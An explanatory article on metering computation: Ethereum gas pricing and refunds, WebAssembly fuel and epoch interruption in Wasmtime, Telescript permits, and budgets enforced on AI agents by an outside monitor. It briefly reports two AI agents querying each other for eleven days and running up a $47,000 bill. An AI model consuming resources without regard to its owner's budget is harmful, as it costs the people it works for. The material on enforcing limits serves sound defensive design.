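# Metering and pricing computation to limit what autonomous agents can consume

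## Why computation is metered and what a meter consists of

Metering means counting what a program uses while it runs and stopping it when an allowance runs out. The mechanism that counts is called a meter, and the total allowance is called a budget or cap. Operators need meters most when they run code that they did not write and have no reason to trust. Ethereum, a public blockchain on which anyone can publish a program, meters computation in a unit called gas. Runtimes for WebAssembly, a portable code format, can meter it in units called fuel. Developers now put comparable limits on AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next step and nearly every step costs money.

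### Why a host counts as it goes

A host, meaning the machine or operator that runs someone else's program, would ideally inspect each program first and refuse any that would never finish. But no general procedure can determine whether any given program will finish. This result, known as the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a checker could correctly predict whether any program stops. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the checker predicts that it stops and stopping if the checker predicts that it loops. The checker would be wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption that it is correct for every program.

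Ethereum's designers started from this result. The white paper on the Ethereum Foundation's site asks whether a malicious user could shut the network down by sending its machines into an infinite loop, and answers with a compulsory limit on the number of steps a program can run. No general method can determine whether a program will ever stop, but running it for 10,000 steps is enough to find out whether it stops within that limit.

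Many programs can be analyzed before they run. *GASOL* (Albert, Correas and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that derives upper bounds on the gas a function can use. For one function in a published Ethereum program, the bound was 1,077 + 40,896 × n, where n is the length of the list the caller supplies. The standard compiler for Ethereum's main language gives only constant bounds and returns infinity when gas use depends on the input or on stored data. This was true of almost 10% of functions in an earlier experiment by members of the same team. Such tools help programmers estimate a fee, but a host that accepts code from anyone needs a method that also works on programs where analysis fails.

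Bitcoin's scripting language bans loops, but such a ban does not sufficiently limit computation in a system where programs can call one another. The Ethereum white paper gives an example of 51 small programs, none containing a loop. The first calls the second twice, the second calls the third twice, and so on down to the last, which does one step of work. Every program is certain to stop, but the last one runs about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) times. A host could try to compute each program's worst case beforehand, but programs can create other programs, and the address a program calls may be a variable whose value is unknown until it runs. The white paper concludes that a language without loops needs the same controls as a language with them.

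### Contracts, guests and agents

A smart contract is a program stored with its own data at an address on a blockchain. It runs when it receives a transaction from a user or a message from another contract. It can then change its data, transfer currency, call other contracts and create new ones. Every machine that validates the blockchain, including those that join years later, runs the same code to confirm the result, so one person's wasteful contract uses computing resources on all of them.

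W3C's *WebAssembly Specification* (2019) defines WebAssembly as a safe, portable, low-level code format. Developers compile programs from other languages into it, and a runtime executes the compiled program, called the guest. W3C designed the format for the web but built in no web-specific assumptions, so guests also run elsewhere, for instance as customers' plug-ins inside a larger service. The Bytecode Alliance's Wasmtime is one runtime for this purpose. The host is the program that embeds the runtime. A guest computes within memory that the host gives it, and can reach files, the network or a clock only through functions that the host provides. The Bytecode Alliance's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* opens with the danger that a guest stuck in a loop can block its host indefinitely.

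An AI agent is a loop around a language model. Ordinary software sends the model a text, called the context, that contains the task and whatever has happened so far. The model returns either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as a web search or a shell command. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the longer text back. The loop ends when the model returns an answer or something outside the loop stops it. Model providers bill by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, and many tools have their own charges. An agent can also start subagents, each with its own loop. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes formal budgets for such systems. It notes that the software around the agent gets the token count for a model call only after the call returns, a difficulty that contracts and guests do not share.

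### The five parts of a meter

The unit is what the meter counts in. A price table lists how many units are charged for each operation. A counter tracks the units used or the units left. The limit is the count at which the program must stop, and a rule determines what happens then.

| Part | Ethereum contract | WebAssembly guest in Wasmtime | AI agent under Ye and Tan's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
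| Unit | Gas | Fuel | Tokens, calls, seconds and dollars, counted separately |
| Price table | The gas schedule | One unit for almost every instruction | Provider's prices, for the dollar budget only |
| Counter | Gas left, kept by the virtual machine | Fuel left, kept by the runtime | A monitor outside the agent, updated after each action |
| Limit | Set by the sender of the transaction | Set by the host | Set by whoever delegates the task |
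| At the limit | Changes undone, fee kept | Guest ended, or paused for the host to decide | Agent halted before its next action |

The entries in the last row differ more in practice than they appear to. Ethereum can restore the state from before a failed execution because all the effects are inside the blockchain. An agent that halts halfway through a task may already have sent an email or deleted a file, and metering cannot undo those actions.

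### Price as deterrent and as conversion rate

A price can discourage use, because someone has to pay it. It also converts different resources into one number, so a single limit can cover them all.

Albert and colleagues list reasons both for charging for gas and for capping it. Having to pay up front discourages senders from making other people's machines do worthless work, and high prices for storage discourage them from filling space that every machine on the network must keep. The cap on total gas stops executions that would otherwise never end, however much the sender is willing to pay.

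Whether a fee deters overuse depends on who pays it. In an early design for Ethereum, contracts paid for their own execution, so a stranger could have spent a contract's money by calling it repeatedly. The Ethereum Foundation's *The Latest EVM* (2014) announced that the sender of the transaction would pay instead. The sender would have to state a maximum number of steps, and the full price of that maximum would be deducted at the start.

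The white paper also works out when a fee deters the right amount of use. Suppose that N miners, the operators who assemble blocks of transactions, have equal computing power, that each operation costs every miner C to process, and that a sender offers a fee of R per operation for k operations. A miner has a 1/N chance of collecting the fee, so the expected reward is kR/N and the processing cost is kC. Including the transaction is profitable only if R > NC, where NC is the operation's cost to the whole network. The designers call the assumptions behind this inaccurate, because computing power may be very unequal and some senders will pay to do harm. They therefore limited the number of operations in each block, since the fee could not always be relied on to limit use.

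The price serves as a conversion rate between resources even if it is not a burden to anyone. In the gas schedule that Albert and colleagues used, writing an item to permanent storage used up to 20,000 gas and an access to working memory used 3. Leaving other charges aside, 100,000 gas covered five writes at the maximum charge or about 33,000 memory accesses. If the rate between the two is right, a limit on total gas also limits storage, so storage needs no separate rule.

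Prices mostly fail to deter an AI agent, because it spends its owner's money. The limit, rather than the price, bounds what it consumes. Ye and Tan cite two agents that queried each other for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000, even though every call had a price. A price may deter the owner, but only once the owner looks at the bill. Software can put the remaining budget into the model's context, and the model may then use less, but Ye and Tan treat this as best effort and leave hard enforcement to the outside monitor.

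A meter can also work without converting resources into a common unit. Ye and Tan keep a separate budget for each resource, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of external cost, and the agent stops when any one of them runs out. Nobody has to decide how many tokens a web search is worth, but the limits are less flexible. An agent that has used its fiftieth call stops even if most of its tokens remain, whereas a single converted budget would let it trade unused tokens for more calls.

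### What makes a meter sound

A meter is sound if a program can never cost its host more than the budget. Three conditions together secure this, as long as the meter refuses any operation that the remaining budget cannot cover:

1. The meter charges for every costly action.
2. Each charge is at least the true cost of the action.
3. Delegation creates no new allowance.

Let c(a) be the true cost of an action a, p(a) its price and B the budget. Under the first two conditions, p(a) ≥ c(a) for every action. Under the third, the actions of every delegated program count against the same B. Summing over all actions gives Σc(a) ≤ Σp(a) ≤ B.

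A toy example shows what each condition contributes. A host gives a program a budget of 100 units, each standing for one millisecond of the host's time. The host offers three operations: *compute*, which takes 1 millisecond; *store*, which takes 25; and *spawn*, which takes 5 and starts a second program. If each operation's price matches the time it takes, the program can compute 100 times, store four times, or mix the two, and the host never spends more than 100 milliseconds.

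If the counter misses *store*, perhaps because that operation runs in a separate piece of software, a program that alternates between computing and storing completes 100 of each before the meter stops it, which takes 2,600 milliseconds. The meter never stops a program that only stores. Wasmtime comes close to this case. One participant in a developers' discussion hosted by the Bytecode Alliance (2022) explained that a guest's call to a host function uses one unit of fuel, however long the function takes, unless the function itself deducts more.

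If the counter does count *store* but the table lists it at 5 units instead of 25, the overrun is limited. The program can store 20 times and use 500 milliseconds, five times the budget. The worst case is the budget multiplied by the largest ratio of correct to listed units for any operation in the table. A single bad entry can therefore set the worst case for the whole meter, because an attacker can write a program that uses only that operation. Attackers have done this on Ethereum with large numbers of underpriced operations.

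The remaining failure can happen even when every price is correct. Suppose *spawn* is correctly priced at 5 units, but each new program gets a fresh budget of 100. The original program can spend its whole budget spawning 20 others, which together use another 2,000 milliseconds. If they do the same, there are 400 programs in the next generation and 8,000 in the one after. Each program stays within its own budget, but the total has no limit. The fix is to take the child's budget out of the parent's. If a parent with 100 units spends 5 to spawn a child and gives it 45, the parent keeps 50, so the total used still can't exceed 100. Ethereum's white paper applies this rule to contracts that call other contracts. Ye and Tan call it conservation and apply it to agents that delegate to subagents.

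### Telescript's permits

Programs that acted for a person and carried a spending limit existed well before blockchains or language models. In the 1990s the company General Magic sold Telescript, a language for mobile agents, which could halt on one computer, travel across a network with their data and resume on another. *System and method for distributed computation* (Helgeson, Steedman and White, 2000), a patent first filed in July 1993, describes "permits" as a guard against deliberate or accidental overuse of network resources. Under General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995), a permit could cap an agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and its charges in a unit named the teleclick. The software running the agents terminated any that exhausted its permit. An agent that created another had to give it part of its own allowance. The 1994 notes *Info on Telescript* explain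 that without secure permits, an agent could clone itself until the machine crashed. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) adds that the agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the operator of that part of the network each set a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. The paper's sample shopping agent limits itself to 90% of its time and computation, keeping the rest for the journey home. General Magic also published a list of known weaknesses, including two that could harm a visiting agent even if the meter worked correctly. Each network operator set its own prices in teleclicks, so an agent could arrive somewhere unexpectedly expensive and exhaust its permit there. Other agents could also run down its allowance by repeatedly asking to meet it, since handling each request used some of its resources.

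## How Ethereum charges gas and stops a program

Ethereum has a single gas schedule for the whole network, whereas Telescript's network operators each set their own prices. Each Ethereum block records the total gas its transactions used, and a machine that reruns the block and gets a different total rejects the block. The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Specification* sets out the procedure as executable code. Its version for BPO2, one of the network's forks (changes of rules that all machines adopt at the same block), gives the rules and prices now in force. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, may change many of the prices, but in December 2026 it was scheduled only for a test network, according to Cryptured's *Ethereum Sets 15 December for Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet* (2026).

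### One transaction from start to finish

The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit, which is the most gas the whole transaction can use, and a maximum fee per unit of gas. The fee consists of a base fee, which the protocol recalculates for every block, and a tip to the validator who assembles the block. Users quote these fees in gwei, which are billionths of ether, Ethereum's currency. A sender who offers at most 5 gwei per unit, including a tip of up to 1 gwei, pays 3 gwei per unit when the base fee is 2 gwei. If the base fee were 4.5 gwei, the tip would shrink to 0.5 gwei to stay within the maximum.

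Every validating machine then takes the same steps:

1. It checks that the maximum fee covers the base fee, that the gas limit fits into the space left in the block, and that the sender could pay for the entire gas limit at the maximum fee. A transaction that fails any of these checks cannot go into the block.
2. It deducts the gas limit times the actual fee from the sender's account.
3. It subtracts a fixed starting cost of 21,000 gas, plus a charge for any data the transaction carries. The program can use what remains.
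4. It runs the program one opcode at a time. The charging function in Ethereum's reference code compares the price of the operation with the gas left, subtracts the price if there is enough, and otherwise raises an out-of-gas error.
5. When the program ends, the machine works out how much gas it used, applies any refund, and returns the money for the rest.
6. The validator receives the tip on each unit used. Nobody receives the base fee, which the protocol destroys.

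In step 2, the machine reserves an upper bound on the cost before the work begins, and in step 5 it replaces that bound with the actual cost. Because the money is set aside first, a sender cannot empty the account during the run and leave the network unpaid. The sender of a transaction that carries a lot of data but does little computing pays a minimum based on the size of the data.

### What operations cost

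The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas* lists the prices. A storage slot is one 32-byte entry in a contract's permanent data.

| Operation | Price in gas |
|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 3 |
| Multiply two numbers | 5 |
| Read a storage slot for the first time in a transaction | 2,100 |
| Read the same slot again | 100 |
| Change a slot that already holds a value, on first access | 5,000 |
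| Write to an empty slot, on first access | 22,100 |
| Call another contract for the first time in a transaction | 2,600 |
| Call the same contract again | 100 |

Writing to an empty slot uses about as much gas as 7,400 additions, with 2,100 gas charged for reaching the slot and 20,000 for filling it. The first access to a slot or contract uses more gas than later ones because the machine may have to fetch the data from disk, and can then cache it. A call uses another 9,000 gas if it transfers currency, and the calling contract also has to give the called contract some of its remaining gas.

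Working memory, which a program uses while it runs and then gives up, has its own formula. If w is the amount of memory in 32-byte words, its total cost is

C(w) = 3w + w²/512,

with the second term rounded down. The program pays only for increases, so extending its memory from w₁ to w₂ words costs C(w₂) − C(w₁). For small programs the price is close to 3 gas per word, and a kilobyte costs 98 gas. The squared term overtakes the linear one at 1,536 words, or 48 kilobytes. The first megabyte costs 2,195,456 gas and the second another 6,389,760.

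If Ethereum charged only a flat 3 gas per word of memory, the largest transaction it now allows could make every validating machine set aside about 170 megabytes for a single program. Because the charge also includes a term that grows with the square of the memory used, that program can reach only about 2.8 megabytes, even if it spends all its gas on memory.

### A transaction that runs out of gas

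Suppose a sender calls a contract with a gas limit of 50,000, at a base fee of 2 gwei and a tip of 1 gwei. The machine deducts 150,000 gwei. The contract writes to one empty storage slot, reads a second slot, adds a constant to that value, and tries to write the result to a third slot, also empty. Loading each constant or slot number costs 3 gas.

| Step | Charge | Gas left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting cost | 21,000 | 29,000 |
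| Load a value and a slot number, write to the first slot | 22,106 | 6,894 |
| Load a slot number, read the second slot | 2,103 | 4,791 |
| Load a constant, add | 6 | 4,785 |
| Load a slot number | 3 | 4,782 |
| Write to the third slot | 22,100 needed | Program stops |

The second write never happens because the machine compares its price with the remaining gas before executing it. The gas used therefore cannot exceed the limit.

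The machine also undoes the first write, although the contract had enough gas for it. In the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Interpreter*, the machine takes a snapshot of all accounts and storage before the program starts. If the program runs out of gas, the machine restores the snapshot and sets the remaining gas to zero. The machine deducts the fee before it takes the snapshot, so restoring the snapshot does not return the fee. The sender has paid 150,000 gwei, and the contract's data is unchanged. With a gas limit of 70,000, the program would have finished after using 67,318 gas, and the sender would have got back the money for the other 2,682.

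Other faults, such as an invalid instruction, have the same effect as running out of gas. A contract can also stop itself on purpose with the REVERT opcode, for instance when the caller has no right to make a request. REVERT came from an Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP), one of the numbered documents in which developers propose changes to the protocol. It undoes the program's changes but does not use up the remaining gas. If the contract in the example had reverted just after the addition, the sender would have recovered the price of nearly all of the 4,785 units left.

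### Why a failed run still costs money

The two halves of the out-of-gas rule block different attacks. If a program that ran out of gas kept its changes, a sender could use the gas limit to make only its first steps take effect. Ethereum's white paper gives the example of a contract that pays out a customer's withdrawal and then reduces the customer's balance. With enough gas for only the first step, the customer would receive the money and still have the balance. Ethereum undoes partial runs, so the contract's author does not need to defend against this.

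If the network refunded the fee for failed runs, an endless loop would cost its sender nothing, even though every validating machine would still have to run it up to the gas limit. An attacker could repeat this indefinitely with the same money. Ethereum keeps the fee, so a failed computation costs at least as much as a successful one of the same length.

Under this rule, honest senders who set the gas limit too low pay in full and get no result. They therefore have a reason to set the limit generously, which costs them little because Ethereum refunds them for unused gas if the program succeeds.

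### Limits on blocks and transactions

A sender's gas limit caps the gas used by one transaction, but someone with enough money could send thousands. The block gas limit caps the total for all transactions in a block. It stood at 60 million in November 2026, and developers were considering raising it to as much as 200 million, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (2026). The specification does not fix this limit, but validators must change it by less than 1/1024 of its previous value with each block. Raising it from 60 to 200 million would therefore take more than 1,200 blocks.

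A transaction can enter a block only if its whole gas limit fits within the block's remaining gas. After it runs, only the gas it used counts toward the block's limit. Because that limit is measured in gas, underpriced operations weaken it, as attackers showed in 2016.

Until recently, a single transaction could take up an entire block. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) proposed in *EIP-7825* to cap each transaction at 16,777,216 gas (2²⁴), regardless of the block limit. They wanted to limit the damage one hostile transaction could do and make the time needed to check a block more predictable. The cap also makes it easier to run transactions in parallel, which is difficult if one of them fills the block. It took effect with the Fusaka upgrade, as Wahrstätter (2025) had announced in *Fusaka Update*. At a block limit of 60 million gas, filling a block now takes at least four transactions.

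The proposers expected few users to notice the cap. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (2025) checked this against about 252 million transactions from six months of Ethereum's history. The cap would have affected 96,564 of them, or 0.0383%, from 4,601 addresses. Almost a fifth of these transactions had limits set higher than necessary. The rest would have had to be split into smaller transactions.

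### The base fee

The gas schedule fixes how much gas an operation uses, and the base fee helps determine the price of each unit of gas in ether. A storage read may cost twice as much ether today as it did yesterday, even though it used 2,100 gas on both days.

The protocol adjusts the base fee after every block by comparing the gas used with a target of half the block limit:

new base fee = old base fee × (1 + (gas used − target) / (8 × target)).

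At a gas limit of 60 million, the target is 30 million. A block that uses exactly the target leaves the base fee unchanged. One that uses 45 million raises it by 6.25%, a full block raises it by 12.5%, and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. These changes compound, so six full blocks in a row double the base fee and twenty raise it more than tenfold.

This rule comes from a proposal called EIP-1559. The *EIP 1559 FAQ* describes the target as a long-term average and the block limit, which is twice the target, as a hard cap. A sudden rush of transactions can therefore make blocks larger for a while, whereas previously it could only drive up fees. If the rush continues, it becomes more expensive with every block. Validators cannot avoid the base fee by filling blocks with their own transactions, because they have to pay it too and the protocol destroys it.

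The base fee does not replace the block limit, because a sender who will pay any price can still fill a block.

### Refunds for freeing storage

Ethereum charges once for a storage slot, although machines may have to keep the entry for years. Its designers therefore offered a rebate to contracts that cleared slots they no longer needed. In *EIP-3529*, Buterin and Swende (2021) found that the rebate had brought far smaller benefits than expected and had caused other problems.

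At the time, clearing a slot that held a value cost about 5,000 gas and earned a refund of 15,000, capped at half of the gas the transaction had used. The surplus of 10,000 could offset the cost of unrelated work in the same transaction. The refund was meant to reduce storage, but it also gave people a reason to store worthless data. Users of a scheme called GasToken filled slots with such data when gas was cheap and cleared them for the refund when gas was expensive.

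Refunds also weakened the block limit. The protocol counts each transaction's gas toward the limit after subtracting the refund, which leaves room for other transactions. With refunds of up to half the gas used, a block could contain nearly twice the work its limit allowed. The base fee would not rise to match, because the protocol calculates it from the same reduced figure. Buterin and Swende pointed out that refunds could therefore keep blocks at double their usual work for much longer than the base fee rule would otherwise allow.

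Their proposal made three changes, all of which are now in force:

- It cut the refund for clearing a slot from 15,000 to 4,800 gas.
- It lowered the maximum refund from a half to a fifth of the gas used.
- It abolished a separate refund for deleting a whole contract.

The least a transaction can pay to reach an occupied slot and change it is 4,800 gas. A refund of that size can cancel the cost of clearing the slot but leaves no surplus to spend elsewhere, which made gas tokens worthless. Buterin and Swende kept the refunds for a program that fills an empty slot and empties it again within one transaction, as contracts do to set a temporary lock while they call one another. In that case, the refund only returns what the program has just paid, and the machine has nothing new to store.

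Ethereum still refunds some gas for clearing a storage slot because abolishing the refund would have encouraged people to leave unneeded data in storage. Someone selling their holdings of a digital token can sell everything, which clears the slot that holds the balance, or keep a tiny remainder. The remainder saves 17,100 gas if they ever buy the token again, since changing an occupied slot costs 5,000 and filling an empty one costs 22,100. Without a refund, keeping the remainder would be the better choice if there were any chance of buying again. A refund of 4,800 makes clearing the better choice unless that chance exceeds 4,800/17,100, or 28.1%. Under the old refund of 15,000, the threshold was 87.7%.

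The reform reduced the amount by which a block can exceed its gas limit, but a block can still exceed it by up to 25%. If every transaction gets back a fifth of its gas, only 80% of the gas used counts toward the limit, so the maximum is the limit divided by 0.8. *Overclocking Blocks with Gas Refunds* reaches the same result by adding up the space that successive refunds free. With a limit of 45 million gas, the first refunds free 9 million, refunds on that work free another 1.8 million, and so on, bringing the total to about 56.2 million. At today's limit of 60 million, the maximum is about 75 million.

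In *EIP-7778*, Adams and Wahrstätter (2024) proposed separating the two counts. Senders would keep their refunds, but the block would count all the gas used before refunds were subtracted. The Ethereum Foundation's *Test Fork Transition* already includes this change in its tests for the coming fork. The refunds themselves may soon be dropped. A more recent draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal concludes that the incentive to clear storage has not worked in practice, and relies instead on charging more accurately for new storage when a contract creates it.

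## How WebAssembly runtimes count and interrupt code

Ethereum's virtual machine checks that enough gas remains before it executes each opcode. Wasmtime compiles a WebAssembly program to machine code before running it, and a separate check for every instruction would slow the program badly. The compiler therefore builds the counting into the machine code, which checks the count only at certain points. Developers can choose between fuel, which counts instructions, and epochs, which follow a clock.

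### Fuel in compiled code

Under the rules in Wasmtime's *config.rs*, a guest starts with no fuel, so the host must first give it an allowance. The compiler then works through each function of the guest and adds code to it. Wasmtime's *func_environ.rs* contains the procedure:

1. The compiler adds up the prices of the instructions in each stretch of code that has no branches, and inserts a single addition that charges for the whole stretch.
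2. At the start of every function and of every round of a loop, it inserts a check of whether any fuel remains.
3. Before a function calls another or returns, the inserted code saves the count where the next function can find it.
4. If a check finds no fuel left, the guest's code calls the runtime, which either ends the guest for good or pauses it and lets the host decide whether to resume.

Wasmtime stores a fuel allowance of 10,000 as −10,000 and adds each charge to it, so a check only has to test whether the number has reached zero. It reports the fuel left to the host as a falling count.

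The runtime stores the fuel count in its own data, which the guest program can't access. Dayal (2025), in *Feature request*, suggested moving the count into the guest program for speed. Other developers objected that the guest could then change it. They also expected little speedup, because the compiled code already updates the count directly and calls the runtime only when fuel runs out.

Wasmtime's *tunables.rs* sets how many units of fuel each instruction consumes by default. Most consume one unit, and a few consume none, such as those that only mark where a block of code begins or ends. Hosts can substitute their own table, which assigns each instruction from 0 to 255 units.

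In Wasmtime, instructions that handle data in bulk consume an extra unit of fuel for each byte, element or page. Copying a block of memory used to consume one unit regardless of the block's size, which undercounted the work of large copies. *Test/adjust fuel consumption in bulk* (alexcrichton, 2026) completed the change to metering by size and added tests that an oversized operation of each kind runs out of fuel. Interrupting a bulk operation partway can also break the runtime's internal state. RustSec's *Preemption and traps during bulk operations enable breaking internal VM state* records a low-severity flaw of this kind, since fixed, in some releases of versions 46 and 47.

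### A loop that runs out of fuel

Wasmtime's developers test the counter on a small function that counts down from 10 to 0. In each round of its loop, it reads the current number, loads the constant 1, subtracts, stores the result, and jumps back to the start if the result is not zero. That makes five instructions per round. Entering the function costs one unit and setting the number to 10 costs two, so Wasmtime's test expects a total of

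1 + 2 + 5 × 10 = 53 units.

If the host allows only 30 units, the function reaches the loop with 27 left and has 2 left after five rounds. Since 2 is more than zero, the check lets a sixth round begin. That round uses 5 units and takes the count to −3, and the next check stops the function.

The guest has used 33 units, an overshoot of 3. Ethereum would have stopped before the first operation that the remaining gas could not cover. Wasmtime counts the units for a whole stretch of code at once and detects the shortfall at the next check. For ordinary instructions, the overshoot cannot exceed the units counted for the code between two checks. That code contains no complete loop, so the length of the function limits the overshoot.

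Charging in batches also makes the count less exact if a guest crashes for another reason, such as reading outside its memory, because the crash may come before the code has recorded the latest charges. The limit still holds, but hosts that need exact figures can't rely on the count after a crash.

### When the count repeats

The Bytecode Alliance describes fuel as completely deterministic. A program given the same fuel always stops at the same place, or always finishes, unless something else makes it behave differently. For example, a program that reads the time or a random number can take a different path on each run and use a different amount of fuel.

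Crabbox's *Deterministic Perf Evidence* is a design for detecting when a change to a program makes it do more work, with fuel as the measure. It requires developers to fix the following:

- the compiled guest, the compiler that produced it, and the arguments it receives
- the version and settings of Wasmtime
- the contents of every file the guest can read
- the clock, random numbers and all other results that host functions return
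- the order of execution, with no pauses, epoch interruptions or guest code running in parallel.

Crabbox's developers give the guest a scripted clock and a fixed stream of random bytes. Before they rely on a count, they want 20 identical results on each of two processor architectures. Processor speed and other work on the machine should not affect the count, because Wasmtime counts the guest's WebAssembly instructions, not the machine instructions they are compiled into.

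Wasmtime's developers have never promised what one unit of fuel means, so fuel counts can change between versions. One of them made this point while reviewing a change by alexcrichton that altered the fuel use of any guest that copies data in bulk. Anyone comparing counts between machines therefore has to run the same version on all of them.

### Epoch interruption

cfallin (2022), a Wasmtime developer, introduced a cheaper mechanism in *Add epoch-based interruption for coop*. The host keeps a number, the current epoch, and raises it at regular intervals, for instance once per millisecond. It also gives each guest a deadline, which is a later value of that number. The compiler inserts code that compares the two at the start of each function and whenever a loop goes back to its beginning. Once the number reaches the deadline, the runtime ends the guest, pauses it, or calls a function of the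 host's choice that can extend the deadline.

Checks in loops alone would not be enough, because a guest can make a billion calls without a loop. One function calls a second ten times, the second calls a third ten times, and so on for nine levels, much like the 51 small programs in Ethereum's white paper. Apart from bulk operations, a guest can run at most the length of one function between checks if the runtime also checks at every function entry.

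If the host raises the number every T milliseconds and sets the deadline d steps ahead, the guest has between (d − 1)T and dT milliseconds before the deadline, because the current interval has already begun. It then runs until the next check. The amount of work it completes in that time depends on the processor and on what else the machine is doing, so the same program with the same input may stop at different points on different runs, or finish on some of them.

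Epoch interruption is good enough for many hosts. *Add epoch interruption to WASM engine for cooperative yielding* (Brandt, 2025) set the epoch interval to 100 milliseconds in the code editor Zed. The editor's extensions pause regularly to let other work proceed, and the exact instruction at which they pause does not matter.

The Bytecode Alliance puts the slowdown from epochs at around 10%. Wasmtime's developers measured 14.4% on a benchmark that runs SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, as a guest. A developer who posts as pepyakin measured a 24–34% slowdown from fuel on small test programs. The difference between the two mechanisms depends heavily on the program, and in some measurements guests ran two to three times as fast with epochs as with fuel. The inserted code also makes the compiled program larger. When cfallin compiled SpiderMonkey, the output was 54 MB with neither mechanism,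 62 MB with epochs (15% larger) and 68 MB with fuel (26% larger).

Fuel slows the guest more than epochs do because the guest has to keep updating its own counter and writing it to memory, whereas with epochs it only reads a number that rarely changes.

An unfinished feature in Wasmtime would further reduce the overhead of clock-based interruption. At each check, the guest reads from a particular page of memory without comparing anything. To interrupt the guest, the host makes that page inaccessible, so the next read faults and returns control to the runtime. On the SpiderMonkey benchmark, this reduced the slowdown from 14.4% to 2.8%.

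### Checking fuel late

pepyakin proposed a compromise that would keep the exact count but remove the checks from the guest's code. A separate thread would prompt a look at the counter 10 to 100 times a second and stop the guest if it had used too much. In pepyakin's tests, removing the checks reduced the overhead from 24–34% to 10–25%. A prototype that also kept the counter permanently in one of the processor's registers reduced it to about 5%.

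A guest could then run for up to a tenth of a second past its limit, and would stop at a different instruction each time. That is acceptable if the host discards everything an over-limit run has done, as a database does when it rolls back a transaction. The host then only needs to know whether the guest finished within its limit. The answer is the same on every run, because the count is exact and the runtime checks it once more when the guest finishes, which catches any guest that passed its limit after the last periodic check.

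The design also included a check whenever the guest called a host function. A guest that had exceeded its limit could keep computing for a while, but could not write a file or send a message. The number of extra instructions would vary, so the guest's memory would still be in an unpredictable state. Wasmtime's ordinary fuel is the better choice for a host that wants to keep the guest's partial results, or to add fuel and let it continue, because otherwise identical runs could give different results.

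Wasmtime's developers were open to the idea, but stopping a program safely at an arbitrary instruction was complicated, especially across several operating systems. The work lapsed for about three years. A participant later explained that the team behind the work had left WebAssembly and built its own virtual machine because it needed other properties besides fast metering.

### What fuel does not count

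Fuel counts the guest's instructions, so it misses the host's work and much of what determines how long an instruction takes.

| Not counted | Separate limit |
|---|---|
| Time inside host functions | A timeout on each call, set by the host |
| Memory and data the host handles for the guest | Caps on open resources and on data per call |
| Compilation | A time limit on the process that compiles, or compilation in advance |
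| The guest's own memory, except for a small charge when it grows | Caps on memory, tables and stack |
| Cache misses and other delays in the processor | A limit on clock time |

Parsons (2022), in *Fuel and async execution*, asked whether a guest that sleeps for a long time uses much fuel. It does not, because sleeping is a call to the host, which uses one unit of fuel by default. Epochs do not interrupt the sleeping guest either, because it cannot reach its next check while it waits for the host. Wasmtime's developers recommend host functions that give up control while they wait, so that the host can cancel them after a set time.

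A guest can also make the host use memory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Wasmtime's implementation of WASI, the standard set of host functions for files, clocks, networks and similar services. A guest could crash the host by opening resources without limit or making it set aside buffers of any size. The developers added four caps. By default, Wasmtime 42 allows a guest one million open resources, 128 MiB of data copied to the host per call, 64 MiB of random bytes per request and 32 KiB of HTTP headers. The cap on copied data is meant as a coarse fix for many possible problems. Fixes for older versions contain the same caps, but set so high that, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27204 Detail*, they do not prevent the problem until the host lowers them. The developers chose those values to avoid breaking existing programs.

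The guest's own memory needs a cap because fuel does little to limit its growth. By default, adding a gigabyte of memory uses about 16,000 units of fuel, whereas filling it uses more than a billion. The settings in Wasmtime's *store.h* let the host limit the size of each memory and the number of memories and tables. A memory cap also limits how long a guest can run between epoch checks, because the guest checks the epoch only once before it copies a block of memory. A guest with 128 GiB of memory could copy all of it without interruption. The stack, which holds data for functions in progress, has a separate limit of 512 KiB by default.

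Compilation happens before the guest can use any fuel, so a fuel budget does not limit it. Crabbox's design runs Wasmtime in a separate process with a time limit and operating-system limits on memory and processes. Its developers treat these measures as mandatory even when a guest has a fuel budget.

A fuel budget is not a time budget, because a memory read uses one unit of fuel whether the data is in the processor's cache or has to come from much slower main memory. In *How to limit guest code execution*, matthew-a-thomas (2026) wanted to restrict guests to a certain amount of fuel per second. cfallin advised budgeting clock time instead and using fuel or epochs only to regain control at intervals. If every guest may run for 1 millisecond per second, one processor core can handle a thousand guests, less some overhead. Fuel limits don't allow this calculation, because a thousand units can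 take very different amounts of time.

### Blockchains and cloud hosts

matthew-a-thomas preferred fuel anyway, because he was designing an imaginary processor whose results other people could verify. Blockchains have the same requirement. If one validator's machine stops a contract that another's allows to finish, the two disagree about what the blockchain contains. Epochs would cause such disagreements regularly, since a slow machine would stop contracts that a fast one completes.

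Validators need more than repeatable fuel. One blockchain design runs guests in wasmi, a WebAssembly interpreter that by default accepts programs in text as well as the usual binary format. The developers leave out the text feature because if only some validators had it, they would disagree with the others on whether a transaction containing a text program was valid. The design also sets the fuel allowance and memory cap before loading a guest, because a guest can contain code that runs as soon as it loads.

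A cloud host can usually limit clock time instead of fuel because it doesn't have to agree with other machines on the result. A clock limit directly keeps one customer's guest from delaying the others, and it adds less overhead than fuel.

A host that runs an AI agent's tools as WebAssembly guests can use fuel or epochs to stop a tool that loops forever. But a tool that queries a website or a database spends most of its time waiting for host functions, and could run up a large bill while using very little fuel. The host has to count calls to those functions separately.

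## Attacks on operations priced too low

Like Wasmtime's fuel, Ethereum's first gas schedule took little account of how long it takes to fetch data. It charged little more for some disk reads than for arithmetic. In September 2016 an unknown person or group began to exploit this and slowed the network for weeks. Developers raised the prices, but the stored data kept growing, and by 2019 researchers could again make a block take more than a minute to process.

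### Disk reads for 20 gas

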